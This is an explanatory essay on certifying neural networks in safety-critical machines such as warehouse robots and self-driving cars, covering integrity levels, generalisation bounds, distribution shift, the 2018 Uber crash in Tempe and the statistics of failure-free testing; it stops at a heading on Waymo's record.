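# Assuring neural networks where failure can kill: generalisation, interpretability, manipulated inputs and the certification of robots near people

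## How safety-critical systems are approved, and what a neural network is

A safety-critical system is a machine or piece of software whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes, railway signals and the emergency-stop circuits of factory machines. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to supply assurance, which is the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence that it is acceptably safe. For many products, an authority or accredited body then examines the evidence and formally decides whether the product meets stated requirements, which is called certification. For others, the manufacturer may do the assessment itself against published standards.

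Engineers developed these methods for hardware, and later for software that programmers write line by line. A neural network is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead. Developers use neural networks for tasks that are very hard to program by hand, such as finding a person in a camera image.

A hypothetical robot carries goods through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, in aisles where people also work. Its camera sends images to a neural network, which outputs whether a person is ahead. If so, the robot has to stop before contact. For now, we assume the robot has no other way to detect people.

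### Hazards, risks and safety functions

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy moving object that could strike someone or pin them against a rack. Risk combines how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The international standards body for electrical technology defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" in its overview of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems (IEC, 2022). So a safe system still carries some risk, at a level that society currently tolerates.

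A designer can list the hazards only after fixing where and how the machine will work. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide to the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, starts with the limits of the machine: its space, its lifetime, its intended uses and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as workers defeating a safeguard. For automated vehicles and robots, the conditions of use are usually called the operational domain. The warehouse robot's domain might be indoor aisles with dry level floors, lighting above a stated minimum and adults on foot. This description leaves unclear whether "on foot" includes someone kneeling to pick up a dropped box, or someone behind a carton that hides them from the knees to the chin. The designer has to decide, because the safety evidence only covers conditions inside the domain.

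Designers first try to remove a hazard, for example by making the robot lighter or slower. Safeguards deal with what remains, and many depend on a safety function, a function whose failure can directly raise the risk of harm. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary of the standard's latest revision from the German social accident insurers, lists what designers must document about each safety function, including the event that triggers it, the reaction, the time allowed between the two, and the necessary reliability. For the robot, the trigger is a person within a set distance ahead, which depends on the brakes and on how fast people walk, and the reaction is to brake to a standstill. The time allowed has to be short because the robot covers 15 centimetres every tenth of a second.

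### Integrity levels and their target rates

An integrity level grades how reliable a safety function must be, or how rigorously its developers must work. Each industry has its own scale: safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4 in general industry, performance levels (PL) a to e for machinery, automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) for cars and development assurance levels (DAL) for aircraft.

Under ISO 13849-1, the required performance level (PL) depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether someone is in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still avoid the accident, for instance because the machine moves slowly. A loaded robot can permanently injure someone, and people share its aisles all day, but at walking pace most of them have a chance to step aside. This leads to PL d, the second-highest level. If they could not avoid the robot, perhaps because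 of a blind corner, the result would be PL e.

Each level has a band of permitted failure rates. The machinery bands, from Hauke and colleagues, are less strict than the aviation target in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aircraft.

| Target | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval in nonstop operation |
|---|---|---|
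| PL d, SIL 2 | one in ten million to one in a million (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶) | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| Catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft | on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less, per flight hour | about 114,000 years or more |

If each warehouse robot runs 5,000 hours a year, the upper limit of PL d allows one dangerous failure per 200 robot-years, so a site with 200 robots could have an average of one a year. A dangerous failure means that the stop function no longer works, which leads to an accident only if someone is in the robot's path.

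In aviation, "catastrophic" means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing a goal of less than one accident per ten million hours among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. FAA guidance also requires designers to assume that any single component can fail, however low the calculated probability, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic.

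All these rates describe random hardware faults, such as a relay contact that welds shut or a transistor that burns out. Engineers can estimate them because large numbers of identical parts fail at fairly steady rates. ISO 13849-1 treats the rate as constant, so it equals one divided by the mean time to a dangerous failure. In all but its most demanding architecture, the standard lets a designer claim a mean time of at most 100 years (876,000 hours) for a control channel. That gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is slightly too high for PL d. The designer therefore has to add self-tests, or a second channel that can stop the robot on its own. The two channels must also fail independently, because according to Hauke and colleagues, the benefit of redundancy almost disappears once a tenth or more of the dangerous failures have a common cause.

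### How engineers judge conventional software

Software doesn't wear out, but a programming error is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers call such faults systematic. Hauke and colleagues quote about 25 errors per 1,000 lines of normal software and two or three per 1,000 lines of well-written software.

Counts like these don't convert into failures per hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the predecessor of the current guidance, excluded software from its probability methods because it is "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that may remain after development and testing. Approval bodies instead judge software mainly by how rigorously people developed it. The FAA uses the term "development assurance" for the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have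 found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Exhaustive testing would be more direct, but a complex system has too many states to test.

Safety standards demand more rigour when failure could do more harm. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels, based on the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. Level A has the most rigorous objectives and level E has none (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). Machinery standards work in a similar way, and a label such as PL d combines a hardware failure rate with a set of working practices for the software.

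To see how these practices work, suppose the robot had a bumper with a switch in it. A hazard analysis shows that the robot could crush a foot, so engineers write a requirement that the program cut motor power within 50 milliseconds of the switch opening. They design the program, divide it into modules and write the code. Then they test in the opposite order, checking each module against its own design, then the modules together, and finally the whole program against the original requirement. On a diagram, the steps down from requirement to code and back up through the tests form a V, so this process is called the V-model. At the higher safety levels, people who didn't write the code check the work, and the developers keep records that link each requirement to its code and tests.

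A great deal depends on the written requirement, because faultless code will still do the wrong thing if the requirement is wrong. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery, in which the primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of cases and in design and implementation in 15%. The sample is small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But Holloway and Graydon came to a compatible view when they reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C. They found that it fundamentally relies on system requirements and a separate safety process, both of which come from outside the software work.

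They had to reconstruct that reasoning because DO-178C leaves much of it unstated. A safety case sets the reasoning out. The common definition they quote is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The robot's safety case would claim that the robot stops before it touches anyone, and would support this with narrower claims about the brakes, the camera and the network, each with its own evidence.

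### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable settings. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and numbers come out, such as one score for "person" and another for "no person". Between them lie layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by settings called weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe one of the most popular choices, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero:

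output = max(0, bias + weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + …)

Without the non-linear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the network could only separate "person" from "no person" with a flat boundary.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no biases. With inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the calculation goes like this:

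- First layer: z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = ReLU(3) = 3, and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−1) = 0.
- Second layer: z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) = ReLU(3) = 3, and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂) = ReLU(−3) = 0.
- Outputs: y₁ = z₃ = 3, and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄ = −6.

The first output is larger, so the network assigns this input to the first class. A network for camera images does the same kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels supplies 921,600 inputs, and such networks commonly have millions of weights.

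Those weights are set by training rather than chosen by an engineer. In supervised learning, the usual method for a task like this, developers collect examples with the correct answers attached, in this case thousands of images with any people labelled. The weights start at roughly random values. The network processes an example, a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the label, and calculus shows which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss.

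A single weight is enough to show one step of training. If the output is the weight times the input, an input of 2 and a starting weight of 0.2 give an output of 0.4. The right answer is 1, so the squared error is 0.36. The slope of the error at this weight is −2.4, so a larger weight would give a smaller error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from the weight raises it to 0.32, and the error falls to about 0.13. Training repeats this for all the weights at once, over many passes through the examples, until the error stops falling.

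Developers train a neural network on only part of their data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of the European aviation regulator EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, describes three sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate networks. They keep the test set out of both steps so that it can provide an unbiased estimate of the chosen network's performance. Repeatedly using the test set to choose a network can make that estimate unreliable.

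After training, developers normally freeze the weights. The robot then runs a fixed function that gives the same output for the same image, apart from small numerical differences between processors. But the computer in the product usually differs from the one that trained the network, and developers often simplify the network to run on it. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to verify the important properties again on the final hardware.

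A model can also keep learning in service, adjusting its weights as new images arrive. This makes it much harder to approve, because test results describe only the network that was tested, and each update changes it. Even in ordinary control systems, changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the incidents in the study that the IEC cites.

### Where the network leaves the conventional route

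Suppose the robot's frozen network fails to detect a person. Nothing has worn out, and every robot in the fleet would miss the person if given the same image. By the definitions above, this is a systematic fault, so the calculation for random hardware failures doesn't cover it. A second copy of the network would also miss the person if given the same image.

That leaves rigorous development, which begins with a precise requirement. IEC illustrates a safety function with a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. A gauge can measure that pressure, but there is no comparable definition of a person in terms of pixels, which is much of the reason for training a network. DGUV notes that the software section of the machinery standard's 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

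Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, examine five limitations of the networks that self-driving cars use to interpret camera images. Two of them concern heavy computing needs and physically implausible outputs. The other three undermine the evidence itself, for the warehouse robot as much as for a car:

- Generalisation: a network that does well on its test images may still fail in conditions that the data didn't represent, such as a new warehouse or an unusual posture.
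- Interpretability: engineers can print out every weight but can't read the design from them, so a reviewer has no practical way to find the error that will one day cause a miss.
- Robustness to manipulation: someone who deliberately changes the input, perhaps with no more than a printed patch on a jacket, may cause the network to output "no person" with a person in full view.

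## Generalisation: why good test results may not hold in use

Generalisation is how well a trained network performs on inputs outside its training data. The warehouse robot's developers can measure it only on images they already have, but the safety case has to cover images the camera will record later, perhaps in a warehouse that has not been built yet. The developers therefore have to assume that their test results will hold for those later images.

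### Three error rates and the assumption that links them

The training error is the share of training images that the network gets wrong. A low training error is weak evidence of safety, because a large network can memorise its training images. The test error is the share it gets wrong among images that the developers held back from training. The error in use is the share it would get wrong across everything the robots encounter in service, with common situations counting for more than rare ones. Nobody can measure this before the robots go into service, so developers estimate it from the test error.

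The estimate is sound if the test images and the images in service come independently from the same distribution. "The same distribution" means that each kind of image is as likely in testing as in service. If 2% of the images in service show someone kneeling, each test image must also have a 2% chance of doing so. "Independently" means that one image gives no information about the next. Video breaks this condition because a camera that takes ten images a second records nearly identical ones. A test set of 10,000 frames from a short recording may contain only a few dozen distinct scenes.

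*Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP, 2024) calls this a strong assumption and warns that real data often violate both parts of it. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work for the regulator, EASA, but the views are their own.

### What a test set can guarantee

If the assumption holds, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading a test can be. For n test images and a margin ε, it states:

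probability that test error and error in use differ by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05. With 10,000 images, that gives:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014

Testing on 10,000 images estimates the error rate in use only to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the robot's network gets 100 of them (1%) wrong, its true error rate could be as high as 2.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The EASA project calculates that a margin of 0.01 percentage points at 99% confidence needs about 265 million test examples.

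Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious range because it holds for any error rate. When errors are rare, a calculation from the binomial distribution gives a narrower range, here about 0.8% to 1.2%. This is still an error rate per image, and converting it to a rate of dangerous failures per hour takes further assumptions and far more testing.

The guarantee also covers only the average error. Suppose one image in 200 shows someone kneeling. A network that misses every kneeling person, and gets another 0.5% of images wrong for other reasons, still has an average error of only 1%. Developers can discover this by testing the network separately on images of kneeling people, but only if they think to do so, and a test set of 10,000 images would contain only about 50 examples.

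Finally, the calculation applies only to a single network chosen without looking at the test set. If developers try 100 networks on the same images and keep the best, its score may be partly luck. The margin must therefore hold for all 100 networks at once, which changes the 2 in the logarithm to 200 and widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

### Guarantees from the training data

Training makes the same kind of selection on a vastly larger scale, using the training images to pick one network out of all those the weights could describe. A classical generalisation bound is meant to give an upper limit on the resulting error by counting those possible networks.

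This approach fails for large networks because they have too many possible versions. A network with 7 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, takes up 224 million bits, so it has 2 to the power of 224 million possible versions. If developers train it on 60,000 images, the same formula gives a margin of about 36, or 3,600 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is true but useless (mathematicians call it "vacuous"). Reducing the margin to 5 percentage points would take about 31 billion images.

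Other classical measures use the network's flexibility instead of the count, such as how well it can fit randomly assigned labels. Large networks can often fit such labels, so a bound that depends only on flexibility must allow for the network having merely memorised the data, even when it has learned a useful pattern.

PAC-Bayes bounds take account of where training ended up. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over possible weights, called the prior. After training, a second distribution describes the weights that work well. A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the second has moved from the first. In a version by the computer scientist David McAllester, which the EASA project used, the bound is:

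error in use ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1))

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and both errors are averages over networks drawn from the second distribution. With 60,000 images, 95% confidence and a KL of 5,000, the added term is about 20 percentage points, so the bound gives a real but weak guarantee. KL can be this small if many slightly different settings of the weights work about equally well, because training then doesn't have to determine each weight precisely.

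To see whether such bounds help in practice, the EASA project first tried nine of them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of clothing. Across six networks, no bound was low enough to be useful. The lowest value was 1.2, while the gap the team measured between training and test results was at most 0.4. (Both figures are in units of the training loss, which has no upper limit of 1.)

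The team then cut one network from 8.3 million weights to about 425,000. One PAC-Bayes bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8, and test accuracy from 91% to 89%. Even the improved bound guaranteed little, because by the team's calculation the network could meet it while giving the correct type of clothing an average probability of only 37%.

The aviation examples showed the same dependence on size. The table gives McAllester's bound on the gap between average loss in training and in use.

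| Network's task | Weights | Bound before training | Bound after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | about 1,000,000 | 90 |
| Finding dents in aircraft | 7 million | 28,372 | 15 |
| Choosing collision-avoidance turns for drones | about 13,000 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

*MLEAP*, the project's executive summary (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues), concludes that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. The success with the small network is also less useful than it looks, because that network was built to reproduce an existing table of advice, so the developers already had the right answers and a huge amount of training data. The network scores each possible turn, and the scores can be so close that an error of a fraction of a percent changes the advice. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee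 the right turn.

For large networks, the EASA project falls back on what it calls "a bundle of clues": held-out tests, simulation, analysis of individual errors and checks on how representative the data are. These all depend on developers knowing what the network will encounter in use.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in training and testing and the mix in use. Even a small shift can matter. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Across a broad range of networks, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set, though nobody had deliberately made the new images harder.

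Adding training data can worsen test results if the new data is unlike the test data. The EASA project enlarged the clothing set with copies of its images, shifted slightly or rotated by up to 10 degrees. The test error fell until the training set reached about 100,000 images, of which 40,000 were altered copies, then rose as the team added more, up to a million. The team attributes the rise to the altered images outnumbering the originals, which left the training set unrepresentative of the test set. Networks trained on the larger sets may well have been better at recognising tilted clothes, but the test contained only unaltered images.

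Airbus trained the project's speech network only on recordings from French airports, and it performed less well on a wider range of accents. A warehouse robot trained in one company's buildings could similarly perform less well where the lighting, floor colours and work clothes are different.

### Shortcut learning

A network can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, it relies on a feature that accompanies the correct answer in the data but isn't dependably connected to it. If everyone in the robot's training images wears an orange vest, the network can easily reduce its training error by detecting orange. The test images come from the same collection, so it passes the test too. The fault appears in use, when the network fails to detect a visitor without a vest.

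In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Given a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, the network rated the first as more likely to show pneumonia 93% of the time on new images from the same two systems, but only about 82% of the time on images from a third.

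They then found that a network could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 86% on the original task. The high score on familiar hospitals was therefore poor evidence that the pneumonia network had learned to recognise the disease. These results don't prove that it relied entirely on the hospital, and patients at the third site differed in other ways.

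### Networks with equal scores that behave differently

Training starts from random weights, so repeating it on the same data gives a different network. The EASA project lists this among the obstacles to testing. It matters mainly because the resulting networks may behave differently in service. This problem is called underspecification, because the training data and the test score do not determine which of many different networks the developers will get.

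In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on the ordinary ImageNet test, but their accuracies varied more than ten times as widely on pixelated versions of the images. A developer relying on the ordinary test would have picked one more or less by chance.

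Suppose the robot's developers fix a few labels, retrain the network and get the same test score. The new network may still handle dim aisles worse than the old one did, so they have to repeat the tests in difficult conditions, including the ones the old network passed easily.

### Rare events

Even a test set with the same mix of situations as real use will miss most rare ones. If a situation occurs in one image in 100,000, there's a 90% chance that a test set of 10,000 independent images contains no example of it. A robot that processes ten images a second would encounter it about once every three hours on average.

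He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, distinguish two difficulties. The first is that the number of possible scenes grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. They argue that deep learning has greatly eased this. The second, which they call the "curse of rarity", remains. Most data carry almost no information about dangerous events, so it is very unreliable to learn from such events or estimate how often they happen. Simulation can produce more dangerous events, but He and colleagues warn that simulated conditions differ from real ones and can make a system look safer than it is.

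Developers can also give rare cases extra weight during training. Most entries in the table for the EASA project's drone network are advice to do nothing, so advice to act is rare. The team tried penalising errors on the rarer entries more heavily and, separately, adding more examples of them. Eight of the nine bounds did not change. Those bounds depend largely on the sizes of the network and the dataset, so they couldn't show whether the advice had improved in encounters that call for action.

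### Have larger models and more data closed the gap?

Models trained on very large datasets have considerably narrowed the gap between test results and performance in use for recognising objects in photographs. An early example was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP with a conventional network that matched its 76% accuracy on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the conventional network's accuracy fell to 25% and CLIP's to 60%.

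By 2025, standard tests of how models handle unfamiliar conditions had become doubtful. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LAION-C* that models trained on web-scale data have already processed many blurred, noisy and badly compressed images, so a test with such images no longer measures performance on something new. They designed six types of distortion that are unlikely to appear on the web. These were hard for current models, but the best models matched or beat the best human participants.

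This is real progress, and it weakens any general claim that neural networks fail as soon as conditions change. But it doesn't give the robot's developers the evidence they need. Naming the object in a distorted picture is a different task from detecting every person in an aisle, and success rates in such studies fall far short of one dangerous failure in a million hours. Web-scale training also makes it harder to tell which inputs are unlike the training data, since nobody can look through hundreds of millions of images to check.

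Specialists in driving still consider the problem unsolved. In their 2026 risk assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues warn that a network could fail to detect objects in conditions missing from its training data, leading to a fatal collision. They rate the matching security risk as high because an attacker could deliberately put an unfamiliar object in front of a car. These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. They propose measures including more varied training data and detection of unfamiliar inputs during operation. Cima and colleagues go further on detection, saying that any performance guarantee requires a check that inputs fit the intended distribution.

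### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with one operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

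| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
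| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's sensors detected her early enough for it to stop. It was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within the system's own braking limits. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

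The unstable classification is the kind of error a learned model makes, and a woman pushing a bicycle at night is plausibly an unusual input. But this error alone need not have been fatal. Engineers had designed the software to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. A tracker that kept her positions could have predicted that she would cross, even without classifying her correctly.

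According to the NTSB, the design also made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assigned the likely goal of crossing only to people near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone elsewhere would cross from their measured speed, but only if it had classified them as a pedestrian continuously, so the two weaknesses reinforced each other. Driving this route about 50,000 times with its test fleet had not led Uber to correct either weakness.

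The car's response to the emergency was also a design choice. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second without warning the operator. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely. Because it was too late for that, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

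Two other safeguards were missing. Uber's system switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention.

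After the crash, Uber made two software changes that did not require a better classifier. The software would keep an object's movement history when its classification changed, and it would brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

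## How much testing would be enough

Developers who can't derive a network's error rate from its training data can instead test the finished robot directly, by running it for a long time and counting how often it fails to stop for someone. The network's faults are systematic, but the situations that trigger them occur more or less at random as people move around the warehouse, so the failures still have an average rate per hour. A test can put an upper limit on that rate, and a short calculation shows how long the test must last.

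### The failure-free testing rule

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). If λ were high, a long run without failures would be very surprising, so the developers can rule out any rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The limit is where:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/T. The warehouse robot needs PL d, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the test has to last 3 million hours. A fleet of 500 robots working 16 hours a day would take about a year.

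If one failure occurs, the same calculation is done with the probability of at most one failure, e^(−λT)(1 + λT), and the required test grows to about 4.7 million hours. A second failure raises it to 6.3 million. A robot with half the permitted failure rate still has only a 22% chance of passing the original test, which requires 3 million hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 1/28 of the limit.

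For the aviation target of one in a billion, the test takes 3 billion hours, or about 1,000 years with the same fleet. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* made this argument about software in general. Butler and Finelli added that running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem, because showing that they fail independently would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

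In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, because the two death rates would be so close.

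All these figures apply only if the system stays the same and the test has the same mix of conditions as real use. They also exclude failures caused by attackers, which have no natural rate.

The developers also have to notice the failures. Deaths get reported, but if a robot fails to detect a person who then steps aside, the failure goes unnoticed unless someone checks the recordings. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, estimated what it would cost to check a car's vision directly against Germany's road deaths. In their best case, the test needs one labelled image for every 10 metres driven, and a person on the minimum wage takes five minutes to label each one. That would require 1.5 trillion images and cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Automatic labelling would be far cheaper, but the labelling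 software would have to detect the people the network misses.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

Test images cost much less than robot-hours, so a developer might try to calculate how often the robot will fail to stop in time from the network's error rate per image. Suppose the network misses a person in 1% of images, and the robot fails to stop in time only if the network misses the person in five images in a row. At ten images a second, that takes half a second, in which the robot travels 75 centimetres.

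A detector that scores 99% in testing misses a person in one image in a hundred, and the robot fails dangerously if the detector misses someone in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if whatever hides the person in the first image also hides them in the next four, the probability is one in a hundred. If someone steps into the robot's path ten times an hour, the same 99% score could therefore mean one dangerous failure in a billion hours or one every ten hours.

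Real networks are somewhere in between, and modest clustering of misses is enough to invalidate the optimistic figure. If half of all misses are followed by another miss, the probability of five in a row is 0.01 × 0.5⁴, or about one in 1,600, whereas PL d would require one in ten million per encounter.

Failures are likely to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how the inputs that make a system fail often lie close together, so a system that encounters one tends to encounter several. For example, someone kneeling in a dim aisle looks nearly the same from one image to the next. Conditions can also get steadily worse, or one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more.

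A second network would greatly reduce the testing needed if it failed independently of the first. Each network could then miss about one person in 3,200, and both would miss the same person only about once in ten million encounters. Developers could demonstrate that miss rate with about 12,000 test encounters per network, instead of 30 million for the pair. But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks separately, with different data and designs, on small sets of images such as handwritten characters, the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.6. If two networks each miss 1% of people, a correlation of 0.6 means that both miss the same person about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they failed independently. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks views from different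 sensors worked better, though their errors were still far from independent.

Clustering of failures can also weaken the evidence from a long test. Salako and Zhao found that in some scenarios, an assessor who doubts that failures are independent should be less confident after a perfect record than after a record with some failures. A perfect record may mean that the system rarely fails, or that its failures come in long runs and the test happened to miss them. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely.

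### Adding evidence from before the test

Under the 3/T rule, a robot at or above the permitted failure rate would pass the test at most one time in 20. The rule doesn't give the probability that the robot is safe enough, and it doesn't use anything the developers knew before the test.

Bayesian inference can answer the more useful question of how probable each possible failure rate is, given the test results. The assessor assigns probabilities to the failure rates before testing, called the prior, and updates them with the results. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can introduce unjustified assumptions.

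Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Littlewood and others, requires less from the assessor. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor starts with a limited claim, such as 90% confidence that the car already meets an ambitious engineering goal. Many priors fit that claim, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test. The result is the least confidence the assessor can justifiably have that the car meets the required limit.

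For a test without failures, the worst case is that the car either only just meets the goal or is very slightly worse than the limit, because these two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal and p the limit, the odds that the car is safe enough after n miles without a death are:

odds = θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

Zhao and colleagues set the limit, p, at the human death rate and the goal, ε, at one hundredth of it. A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means 19 to 1, so the car needs ln(19/9)/(p − ε) miles, which is 69 million. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the car needs 476 million miles. The other figures in the table come from the same formula, with a goal of one failure in 100 million hours for the robot.

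| Confidence before the test that the system meets the goal | Miles without a death (car) | Hours without a failure (warehouse robot) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 0.75 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 million |
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |

An assessor who is 50% confident before testing that the system is safe enough needs almost as much testing as RAND calculated, while one who starts at 95% needs none because they already have the required confidence.

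This shows how much depends on the prior. In the favourable example, someone has to justify 90% confidence, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods and check how often similar systems later turned out to have faults. The approach is reasonable, but most of the confidence comes from the backup rather than the network, and the developers still have to measure how many of the network's failures the backup catches.

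A prior for the network itself is much harder to justify. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes basing it on how developers built, trained and verified the network, and mentions generalisation bounds as one possible source. For large networks, those bounds are far too weak to support such a prior. There is also no long record of similar networks whose true failure rates are known.

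With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises this method's requirement in the car example from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the ordinary rule's requirement rises from 275 million to 435 million. The increase is so large because, after a death, the worst-case prior is one in which a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

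### What Waymo's record shows

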